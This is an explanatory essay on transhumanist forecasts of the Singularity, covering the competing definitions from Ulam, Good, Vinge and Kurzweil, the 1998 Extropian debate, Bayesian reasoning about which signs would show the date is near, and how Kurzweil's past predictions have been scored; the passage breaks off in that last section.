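# How close the Singularity is according to transhumanists, and what the next five to ten years could show about its timing

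## What do transhumanists mean by the Singularity, and when do they expect it?

Transhumanists believe that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, by slowing or ending ageing, raising intelligence, and perhaps one day running a mind on a computer. Many also expect the Singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to predict. They have been estimating its date since the early 1990s. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave a range of 2005 to 2030. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works for Google, expects computers to match human intelligence in 2029 and the Singularity to follow in 2045.

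In the 1990s, much of the argument over such dates took place on the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group around the philosopher Max More. Vinge joined a long debate there in 1998, and in 2005 he spoke at Accelerating Change, a conference series on the acceleration of technology. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the idea to general readers that same year. People still discuss the dates on technology forums. In a Hacker News thread of October 2025, a commenter called hatmanstack said 2029 had become more credible since the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-5, but called 2045 "highly speculative". Another replied that the bend in an exponential curve depends entirely on how you scale the axis.

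Transhumanists use "the Singularity" to mean at least four different things, two of which are older than the organised transhumanist movement.

### Four meanings

The earliest use of the term that Vinge knew of is in an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, the Hungarian-American mathematician, about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. The changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam gave the idea one sentence in a long memoir, without a date or any mention of thinking machines. Because he was paraphrasing, the word may be his or von Neumann's. This description would fit any change in technology and daily life fast enough that familiar institutions gave way, whatever the cause, a standard so loose that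 one could argue the twentieth century met it in some places.

The British mathematician Irving John Good proposed a mechanism for the Singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion." The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and Good thought it more likely than not that people would build one in the twentieth century.

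Readers often take more from Good's argument than it supports. If its premises hold, improvement can continue past the human level, but they don't determine how fast. A chain of machines, each slightly better than the last and each taking ten years to build, would satisfy every step. An "explosion" also requires each round to take less time than the one before. To see this happen, observers would have to track who or what does the design work in the laboratories and how the time between generations changes, and the public might notice rather late.

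Vinge (1993) used an analogy in *Technological Singularity* to supply the missing premise. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run what-ifs in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running the same simulations at much higher speed would outpace humans by a similar degree, and would build still more intelligent successors on a shorter time scale. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity. He read von Neumann as describing ordinary progress, which alone would bring only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs.

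He also distinguished two grades of superhuman mind. "Weak" superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. "Strong" superhumanity is different in kind, and he illustrated it by asking whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. His claim about prediction depends on the strong grade. He reported that science-fiction writers were already hitting an opaque wall when they tried to extrapolate honestly, because the leading characters of the future would be cleverer than their authors.

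Vinge (2005) explained in a conference talk that he borrowed the term "singularity" to mean a place where some regularity is lost and the rules change. He repeatedly denied that he meant a quantity going to infinity, as the word suggests. In his 1998 replies to critics, he reduced the idea to two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He also allowed that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. Such a mind would fit the first claim but perhaps not the second, because it would still be fairly easy to imagine, so it is unclear whether its arrival would count as a Singularity.

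Kurzweil describes the Singularity as a change in people. According to a summary of his forecasts by Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, brain-computer interfaces would bring artificial components into human decisions during the 2030s. This would mostly rely on nanorobots that enter the brain through the capillaries, and Kurzweil told *The Guardian* that intelligence would grow a millionfold by 2045. He gave a looser description in an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ray Kurzweil*, where he called the Singularity the point at which computers alter what people find important and "change who we are". A very capable machine in a data centre would therefore not be enough without people, presumably a great many, whose thinking runs partly on artificial hardware and who can do far more with it than anyone can now.

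Later writers have blurred the four meanings. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote for the Singularity Institute, a California research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* treats "the Singularity" as a later name for Good's intelligence explosion and cites Vinge and Kurzweil together for it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the same institute, defined it as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. This definition is workable, but it leaves out the merger and the failure of prediction.

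### Several paths, two speeds

In a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) described four paths to the Singularity. The most familiar is artificial intelligence. Another is intelligence amplification, which connects people so closely to computers that the pair counts as superhuman. In 1993 he had thought this might be much easier than artificial intelligence, because in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. The third path is computer networks and their users, considered as a single thinker. In the fourth, which he called Digital Gaia, tiny networked sensors, processors and actuators spread through every artefact until intelligence arises from the system as a whole. In 1993 he had also listed direct biological improvement of the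 human brain.

Vinge counted this variety of paths as one of the strongest arguments that the Singularity is likely, since hundreds of thousands of researchers work on one path or another, many without knowing it. The variety also makes the forecast harder to refute, because three of the four paths would remain open if AI research stalled. The network path is also hard to distinguish from things that already exist. Vinge recalled that when he spoke at an AI conference in 1982, someone in the audience said this version had happened centuries ago.

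In his 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished between soft and hard takeoffs, a distinction later writers kept. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. Vinge placed Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, on the soft side. Vinge himself found a hard takeoff plausible, even likely, but hoped he was wrong because it would leave no room for planning.

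Vinge also took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would never happen. His favourite reason was a half-joking rule he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law (Moore's Law being the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). Under this rule, the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Since the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly, exponential progress in chips would improve software by only the same modest amount every few years, with no runaway. Vinge did not assert the rule as true, but when he ranked his scenarios in September 1998, failure to get beyond software engineering came second, behind a very hard takeoff through fine-grained networks.

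### The dates and what they are dates for

| Forecaster | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965, quoted by Vinge | More probable than not before 2001 | Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine |
| Moravec, as Vinge reported him | 10 to 40 years from 1992, so 2002 to 2032 | Computer hardware equals the raw power of a human brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence exists |
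| Kurzweil, in Mediafax | 2029 | Computers reach human-level intelligence |
| Kurzweil, in Mediafax | 2045 | People merge with AI |

Vinge wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that, for thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising results within the next thirty. When asked in 2010 whether things were on schedule, Vinge kept the same range.

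Moravec's range is for when hardware will match the brain, a precondition for the Singularity, so even if it is right, it doesn't give a date for the Singularity itself. Most participants at an August 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, accepted his estimate, but a minority thought the computers of the day might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Vinge expected the software to be tricky, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

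Kurzweil's two dates are the ones people most often confuse. His 2029 prediction is about machines, and he has changed what he says a machine must do by then. He confirmed 2029 as the year AI passes the Turing test, in which a judge conversing by text cannot tell the machine from a person, when the American radio programme Science Friday interviewed him about his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He added that it would probably happen sooner. According to a summary of a later interview, *The Singularity Countdown*, on the Lifeboat Foundation's site, he set the Turing test aside as too easy and asked for expertise in thousands of fields. He told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, in a conversation quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, that he still predicts 2029 for AGI (artificial general intelligence, here a machine at human level) and that people would not really be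 convinced in 2026.

Kurzweil's 2045 prediction is about people, and he told Science Friday that he was sticking with it. Other writers give the same year but describe a different event. An article in Fortune describes a moment when technology moves too fast for "strictly biological" humans to comprehend, which is close to Vinge's idea. Diamandis, in Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)* (2026), writes of AI surpassing all human intelligence combined and beginning to improve itself, which is close to Good's. The sources also disagree about the size of the change. The Lifeboat summary gives a thousandfold gain in intelligence and Kurzweil's *Guardian* interview a millionfold one, while the Hacker News commenter wrote of machines a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. These figures are multiples of different things, and none comes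 with a unit of measurement.

Vinge and Kurzweil disagree about how soon the Singularity would follow human-level machines. Vinge thought that once a machine equals a human, more intelligent ones follow "shortly thereafter", while Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between the two events. Part of that gap makes sense if Kurzweil's Singularity depends on devices inside living brains, which need medical engineering as well as software. The gap is odd on Diamandis's version, in which a machine matches human experts in every field in 2029. Such a machine would presumably match the experts who build AI, and so could start improving itself before 2045.

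### The Extropians try to pin it down

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson tried to draw a precise claim from all this. According to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians list. Contributions by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later appeared under the same title in *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology of transhumanist texts.

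In a post to the list, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) concluded that the disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people, he thought, would grant that our descendants might build superhuman minds, and a world we cannot picture, given a billion years. Vinge expected the minds within decades and the unrecognisable world a few years after that. Hanson reduced Vinge's reasoning to the claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and gave two facts against it. Economic growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on growth.

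In a debate from which Hanson later selected posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney replied by suggesting that there might be a threshold. All the world's computers together still amounted to very little compared with all the brains, and in a few decades that would reverse. Hanson agreed that this was a plausible way to think about growth, but he estimated that it would make the economy double about every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind.

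He then discussed what he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for an explosion. It came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky supposed that human-equivalent computers do the research on faster computers, and that doubling the speed takes two years of thinking. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The computers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point the formula gives infinite speed.

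Hanson objected that the doubling time had never behaved like this. The world's population had tripled since 1930, and hardware doubling times had not shortened to match. If the industry hired twice as many chip researchers next year, nobody would expect the doubling time to halve. Yudkowsky largely conceded the point, saying that he had meant the model to illustrate positive feedback and that it did not describe a plausible situation. His confidence rested instead on his assessment of his own abilities. Given computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years, with the Singularity following between one hour and one year later. With much less computing power, he thought he would need perhaps ten years. Since he did not expect to wait for better hardware, this amounts to a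 forecast of roughly 2008 for a project begun at once.

Vinge restated his two modest claims and listed scenarios. Hanson then gave up, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In Hanson's view, Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen were not part of the concept, and Vinge was unwilling to defend them. This seems a little harsh, since the 1993 essay does base its dates on the steady improvement of hardware. But that trend can only be used to estimate when computers might be powerful enough, and Hanson was right that Vinge gave little support for the rest of the timetable.

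Others on the list redefined the Singularity so that no date could apply to it. Damien Sullivan argued that firms and markets already produce things no single mind can grasp, so the Singularity "happened already", or we are inside it. Michael Lorrey argued that people will never reach the Singularity because it is a horizon that recedes as they grow more intelligent and see further. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would experience a horizon. He kept the term "Singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and doubted that anyone would remain the same person through it.

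Yudkowsky had no patience with attempts to interpret Vinge. In another message to the list, he wrote that Vinge had noticed the Singularity rather than invented it, and that people should ask about "Earth's Singularity". He had a point, because whatever happens will not depend on anyone's essay. But people still need a description to recognise the event, and the list had produced half a dozen.

### One event, several verdicts

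Suppose a computer passes a strict Turing test in 2029. Kurzweil's prediction for that test would be correct, but the Singularity, which he predicts for 2045, would still be sixteen years away. A follower of Vinge should expect superhuman minds almost immediately. On Good's account, the result would matter only if the machine could also design better machines than its makers can. On von Neumann's, it would matter only when ordinary life started to break down. The economist William Nordhaus, who defines a singularity by the growth rate of the economy, would wait for evidence of faster growth in the national accounts.

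If nobody can point to a greater-than-human intelligence when 2031 begins, Vinge's range will have failed, but the 2045 date will be unaffected. The absence will be weaker evidence against a hard takeoff than it might seem, because those who believe in one expect no obvious precursors. To them, a quiet year looks much the same whether the event is a week or a century away.

Even when Vinge's range of dates ends, people could disagree about whether he was right. In 2010 he described creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and a machine that beats people at nearly everything would not meet that standard. But two of his paths to the Singularity count humans and computers together, so a research team with good AI tools might already qualify.

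By 2036, the 2029 and 2030 dates will have passed, but Kurzweil's final date of 2045 will still be nine years away. Until 2036, that final date can be tested only through the earlier steps he expects, especially the brain interfaces and nanorobots of the 2030s.

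## What would count as a sign that the date is near or far?

An event before 2036 is evidence about a date such as 2045 only if it is more likely on one timetable than on another. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the event if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose an AI system is 90% likely to pass some test by 2031 if the Singularity is coming by 2035, but only 20% likely if it is coming after 2060 or never. The ratio is 4.5, so a pass would multiply the odds of the early date against the late one by 4.5. If the system were 90% likely to pass in either case, the ratio would be 1, and a pass would leave the odds unchanged, however impressive it looked.

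### A worked example

Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a revised opinion. For a hypothesis H and an observation E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Here P(E) is the overall probability of the observation, which you get by adding up P(E given H) × P(H) for every hypothesis.

Suppose an observer gives the Singularity a probability of 0.2 by 2035, 0.4 between 2036 and 2060, and 0.4 later or never. She is waiting for a sign that has a 0.9 probability of appearing by 2031 if the Singularity comes by 2035, 0.5 if it comes between 2036 and 2060, and 0.2 if it comes later or never. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, since nobody has measured such probabilities.

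If the sign appears, her three products are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.08, which add up to 0.46. The probability of the early date rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.46, or 0.39. If the sign does not appear, she multiplies instead by the chances of not seeing it, which are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The products are then 0.02, 0.20 and 0.32, which add up to 0.54, and the probability of the early date falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.54, or 0.04.

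| The Singularity comes | Probability before | Chance of the sign by 2031 | Probability if the sign appears | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| From 2036 to 2060 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Later or never | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.59 |

Even after seeing the sign, she should think the middle period, which includes Kurzweil's predicted date of 2045, slightly more probable than the early one. The probability of the middle period hardly changes whether or not she sees the sign.

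Before 2031 she can also work out how much she expects her probability to change. She has a 0.46 chance of raising it by 0.19 and a 0.54 chance of lowering it by 0.16, so the average change is exactly zero (before rounding). This is true for any choice of numbers, so nobody can consistently expect new evidence to move them in one direction on average. If you are sure that the next five years of news will convince you that the Singularity is near, you already have reason to believe it and should raise your probability today. You can consistently expect other people to come to agree with you, as long as you think their present probabilities are wrong. Kurzweil's remark that people would not really be convinced in 2026 is a forecast of that kind.

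Now suppose our observer believes in a hard takeoff, which Vinge expected to come without obvious precursors. She lowers the chance of seeing the sign before an early Singularity from 0.9 to 0.5 and changes nothing else. If the sign fails to appear, the probability of an early Singularity now falls only to 0.16, instead of 0.04. But if the sign does appear, the probability rises only to 0.26, instead of 0.39. A believer in hard takeoff who gives little weight to quiet years must therefore give little weight to most of the exciting ones too. People who treat each new AI model as proof that the Singularity is near, but would explain a stall by saying that hard takeoffs give no warning, are using different probabilities for the two cases.

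A commenter under an essay by Yudkowsky on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and reasoning, gave an example of an event with no precursors. If you roll a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up, you should expect to need 20 rolls at the start, and you should still expect to need 20 more just before the 1 appears. If the Singularity depends on a single lucky insight, the last year before it could look like any other.

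But the die has a known number of sides, and nobody knows the equivalent number for the Singularity. Someone who thinks a die is equally likely to have 20 sides or 200 does learn from failing to roll a 1. After 20 rolls without a 1, the chance that it has 20 sides has dropped from 50% to about 28%. Uneventful years are evidence in the same way, even for people who expect no warning.

### Smoke without an alarm

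Hard takeoff is one reason to expect little warning. Another, which Yudkowsky gave in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, is that people would not agree on what the warnings meant. He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. In five of the eight groups nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Each student looked to the others to judge whether there was an emergency, and saw them looking calm.

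Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful even though it isn't good evidence of fire, because it lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a fire, and he thinks smoke under a door is stronger evidence. He expects plenty of evidence that AGI is coming before it arrives, but he thinks people will always be able to argue about it, so it will never become socially safe to act.

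Part of Yudkowsky's case is historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Yudkowsky grants that people also called flight decades away when it really was. But he argues that people say "fifty years" when they don't know how to do something, and that not knowing feels the same whether success is two years away or fifty. In the terms of the worked example, an expert's sense of difficulty has a likelihood ratio close to 1. However, he chose two famous misjudgements, and a fair test would need all such statements, including the unremarkable ones that came true.

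He also thinks an achievement can be evidence about the task instead of about AI. In his view, the 1997 defeat of world chess champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's computer Deep Blue mainly showed that a machine can play superb chess without general methods. He took AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, more seriously because its methods looked fairly general. Still, nobody knows whether it was a sign that AGI would arrive within ten years. He wrote that if we could watch a thousand Earths, we might find that a computer Go champion reliably comes ten years before AGI, but we can watch only one.

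This seems to me to be the main point, and it is a more modest claim than the essay's title. Two people can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same event and reach different conclusions. One uses the chances in the table above and moves from 0.20 to 0.39. The other thinks the test was easier than it looked, gives the sign the same chance on every timetable, and stays at 0.20. No experiment can show whose chances are right, but the first person may still have learned something. One reader who thinks AI is further away than Yudkowsky does complained in the comments that his argument "doesn't seem probabilistic enough". I think that is fair, because a sign can be useful without settling the question.

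Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in the essay *Beyond fire alarms*. She accepts that there may be no single event that makes worry about AGI respectable, but points out that people took costly precautions over the ozone hole, recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons without one. Alarms also do several things besides creating common knowledge, such as giving cautious people an excuse to leave without seeming afraid and carrying some authority. Most of these can happen gradually, as more people speak up and as surveys of researchers estimate the risk. She also suggests that people could build alarms on purpose.

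Grace's reply is mostly about whether people will act, and it doesn't address how to estimate when the Singularity will happen. A society could prepare sensibly for it even if its members disagreed by thirty years about the date.

### Vinge's symptoms of approach

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay in which Vinge gave his dates, also describes signs to look for. He expected critics of machine intelligence to get good press until hardware matched the human brain. After that, more signs should appear. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, leaving productive work to a shrinking elite, until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. When he began writing, an idea took decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that his imagination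 might be fading with age. Artists in other fields would face the difficulty that science-fiction writers had faced. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to impress anyone once ordinary technology could produce every visible effect.

The replacement of high-level work is the best sign on Vinge's list, because it requires machines to do something that only capable people could do before. Three other signs could appear even if no superhuman mind were on the way. By 2026 image and video generators have made the comic-book writers' worry very real, but good graphics software would have done the same. The internet and the smartphone are enough to explain why ideas travel faster. Vinge also expected the idea of the Singularity to become commonplace as the event approached. It has become much more familiar, but bestselling books and large investments would spread it whether or not it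 was true.

None of these symptoms would give the date of the final step. Vinge thought the triggering event might surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a later version of the scene, in which a group works through the possible settings of its general theory until one experiment comes out right and the result transforms the world within hours. Vinge based that timescale partly on the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm.

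The sign that most closely matches the present comes from a talk about programming that Vinge (2005) gave in April 2005 to USENIX, an association of computing professionals. He advised his audience not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", but to work out several scenarios and watch for the symptoms of each. As the Singularity approached, he expected software engineering to give way, on the largest projects, to programming that resembled evolution, embryology or teaching. These are the projects that people badly want but can only vaguely specify. The new software would waste far more computing power than programmers did in 2005, and the source of the waste would be harder to see. He wondered whether anyone should trust such software with lives.

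That describes today's large neural networks well. Developers train them on examples instead of writing out the steps, and the networks use enormous computing power in ways that are hard to trace. Vinge deserves credit for the description, but it is less useful as evidence about dates, since a Singularity in 2033 and one in 2055 could both come after a period of trained software. It is mainly evidence against the view that programming would stay as it was.

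*Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008) is less of a checklist than its title suggests. It appeared in a special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, alongside *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008) and other articles. Vinge conceded that anyone who uses trends for outright forecasts is asking for embarrassment. He borrowed Robin Hanson's image of the tasks that only humans can do as dry land and machines as rising water. The land was once a continent but had become an archipelago by the end of the 1900s, and Vinge asked whether any island was safe.

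In this image, you can see which islands have gone under, but you can't say when the last will follow because nobody has measured the height of those that remain. Vinge also noted that the network path might leave no explicit evidence of a superhuman being, while Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because daily life would be so strange.

In his notes for a 2010 conference, Vinge wrote that the developments he was watching felt like "not a trend, but an avalanche". He predicted that AI researchers would achieve everything the optimists had hoped for, but said that if they didn't, the remaining problems would be revelations in themselves. He may well be right, but a prediction that allows for both outcomes can't count as evidence for or against anything.

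### Vinge's symptoms of failure

Unlike most believers, Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. In a short passage of his 1993 essay, he wrote that if the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most people thought, or if machines could not think at all, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The result would look like a golden age and would also be "an end of progress".

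Something like this did happen in the middle of that decade, when the clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped climbing. A reader of Vinge's essay might have counted this as the symptom he described. But the cause was mostly heat, and manufacturers got round it by putting more processors on each chip. Anyone who lists a symptom should therefore also specify its cause, so that people don't count the wrong events.

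The fullest list of signs is in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a talk to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking. Vinge supposed that people never work out how to "do the software". He called the resulting period the Age of Failed Dreams and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their care homes, asking where the Singularity was. The table combines this list with the symptoms from his two 2005 talks.

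| Symptom of failure | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Writing software remains a job for software engineers | Partly absent, because AI systems write much of the code at some leading laboratories while engineers still direct and check the work. |
| Projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly | Absent in AI, where developers have kept turning larger computers into more capable models. |
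| Organisations walk away from projects that no amount of money can rescue | Present, but organisations were doing this before Vinge made his list. |
| Total automation causes disasters, such as a dozen aircraft sent to the same point | Absent in aviation, where human controllers still direct the traffic. |
| Software grows more bloated and pays off less | Unclear, because Vinge gave no measure of the payoff. |
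| Demand for faster chips falls and manufacturers slow down | Absent, since spending on data centres has risen steeply. |
| Hardware and materials research stagnates for lack of better computers | Absent so far in computing, where new generations of AI chips keep arriving. |
| Data storage and other simple structures are the last to stop improving | Impossible to score until the rest of the hardware has stopped. |
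| Strong AI and nanotechnology's general assemblers never arrive, and few people are surprised | Undecided for strong AI, while the assemblers, machines that would build almost anything from molecules, do not exist. |

By these signs, the Age of Failed Dreams has not begun. That is real evidence against one reason for expecting a late Singularity, but it is weaker than the number of rows suggests, because each symptom leads to the next. Software fails to use the hardware, so customers stop buying faster chips, manufacturers slow their plans, and researchers who need better computers get stuck. Since the later symptoms mostly depend on the first, someone who multiplied a separate likelihood ratio for every row would be counting one observation several times.

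Failed software projects are the weakest sign, because large organisations will presumably keep having them whether the Singularity is near or far. According to the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen*, a summary of the talk, billion-dollar projects had already collapsed at the FBI, in air traffic control and at the American tax authority, the IRS. An absence of automation disasters may reflect caution more than good software, since these accidents can't happen if nobody hands a dangerous job entirely to a machine.

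Vinge's list also covers only one way the Singularity could be late, which is that software fails to make good use of the hardware. Governments might instead restrict AI, a war might destroy the chip factories, or machines might become excellent at most work and still fail to produce anything that people cannot understand. Someone relying on the list would see nothing wrong in these cases until quite late.

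### Canaries

Writers on AI have looked for an early warning sign like the canaries that coal miners took underground because gas harmed the birds before it harmed the men. The sign would be an achievement that comes well before human-level intelligence and reliably leads to it. Finding one that comes early enough is hard. A machine that could do everything a person can would be a conclusive sign, but it would give no warning because it would already have human-level intelligence.

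In 2020, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, proposed several early warning signs in *MIT Technology Review*. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that decide for themselves what to learn and from which data. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in a number of cities, but most people haven't taken them as a sign that the Singularity is near. The third proposal looks stronger, because choosing the problem is much of what AI researchers do, and a machine that did it well could contribute to the process Good described.

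As with the taxis, machines have often met proposed tests like these without settling the question. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as tasks that people once expected to show that AGI was imminent. Machines have since done them, at least by some standard, but there is no general agreement that AGI is imminent. The 2008 special report contains an even clearer case. In it, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing whether a machine was conscious by asking it to describe concisely what was in a picture and how the parts were related. They wrote that no program came close. Current AI models routinely describe pictures, but people still argue, much as before, about whether machines can be conscious.

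In the same report, the roboticist Rodney Brooks said any true AGI would need four abilities together: a two-year-old's object recognition, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding. He thought machines might need ten years to acquire them, or a hundred. This combination is harder to pass by a trick than any single test, and it shows which abilities are still missing. Dexterity currently seems furthest behind. But Brooks expected the Singularity to be a period rather than an event, so on his view even a machine with all four abilities would not be a sign that a sudden change was coming.

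Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone offered a method for choosing canaries in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). They pick an event worth anticipating, such as human-level machine intelligence, and ask experts in different fields which milestones would come before it. The experts then draw a map with arrows from each milestone to the others it would help bring about. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good candidate, because several kinds of progress depend on it. David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, uses the similar term "canary signals" for developments that should make people expect AGI sooner.

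The map is more useful than a list of impressive feats because it can identify milestones that nearly every route to AGI passes through. Such a milestone should be likely soon if AGI is near and unlikely soon if AGI is far off, which gives it a high likelihood ratio. Chess would have failed this test, since little else turned out to depend on it. Yudkowsky wrote, however, that to know AGI is far away we would need to know which pieces of the puzzle are missing and how hard they are to find, and that we probably won't understand this until the puzzle is complete. If he is right, the experts' arrows on the map are guesses too. But the guesses would be recorded, and if a milestone arrived without the progress it was meant to unlock, we would know that part of the map was wrong.

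At a conference where a panel of AI experts had agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One suggested a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and the other a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result had recently been 50 or 60%, and according to Yudkowsky, a paper reported about 70% within months. That was still below the predicted limit, but much closer to it. One of his readers suggested asking researchers in surveys what their personal fire alarm would be, and another wanted them to say how much warning it would give. Such answers would at least make it harder to claim, once a task had been done, that it had always been easy.

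### Which signs separate the timetables

Some signs, such as data-centre spending, would appear on almost any timetable. Companies build data centres because they expect to profit from AI, but they could make large profits from systems that never lead to a Singularity, or build too much and lose money. The table gives rough guesses for this sign and two others, using the same starting probabilities as the worked example. Readers who disagree with the guesses can substitute their own and redo the calculations.

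| Sign, by 2031 | Chance if the Singularity comes by 2035 / from 2036 to 2060 / later or never | Early date if the sign appears | Early date if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy spending on data centres continues | 0.95 / 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| AI systems design their successors without human help, at shorter and shorter intervals | 0.8 / 0.2 / 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Demand for AI chips collapses | 0.1 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

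Continued spending raises the probability of an early date only from 0.20 to 0.22. A halt would change the estimate more because it would be a surprise. AI systems that design their own successors are a much better sign that the date is near, since Good's argument requires them and they would not be expected so soon on a slow timetable. But unless the intervals between successive systems also shorten, machines that write most of the code would be just as consistent with a productive software industry.

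Job automation is evidence of middling strength. If the Singularity is near, automation should come sooner and go further, but a Singularity in the 2050s could also follow decades of it. Most single test results are weaker evidence, unless someone has said beforehand what else should follow from them. Public excitement about the Singularity is weaker than any of these, because it rises and falls with the news that people are trying to interpret.

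A collapse in demand for chips would be evidence against the early date, but it would barely help decide between the other two. Under the guesses above, it would raise the probability of the middle period only from 0.40 to 0.42. Investors have lost faith in AI before and come back to it, and a crash in 2029 would leave sixteen years for a recovery before 2045. Progress on the brain interfaces that Kurzweil expects would be a better test of his date than anything in the chip market.

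## How have earlier predictions fared, and have the dates moved?

Kurzweil does not expect brain interfaces and nanorobots until the 2030s, but he has published dated predictions since the 1980s, and many of the dates have passed. In his late-1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he described the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Several people have since scored his predictions, and their results range from 7% to 86% right. They mostly judged the same kinds of gadgets, so their results differ more because of how they scored the predictions than because they disagreed about the facts.

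### Kurzweil's own score

Kurzweil calculated the 86% figure himself. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) divided his account of 2009 into 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86%. By "essentially correct" he meant that a prediction had not quite come true by the end of 2009 but probably would within a year or two. He repeated the figure to Fortune (2017) and added that 78% of the predictions had been right "exactly to the year". When the interviewer asked for a miss, he named self-driving cars by 2009.

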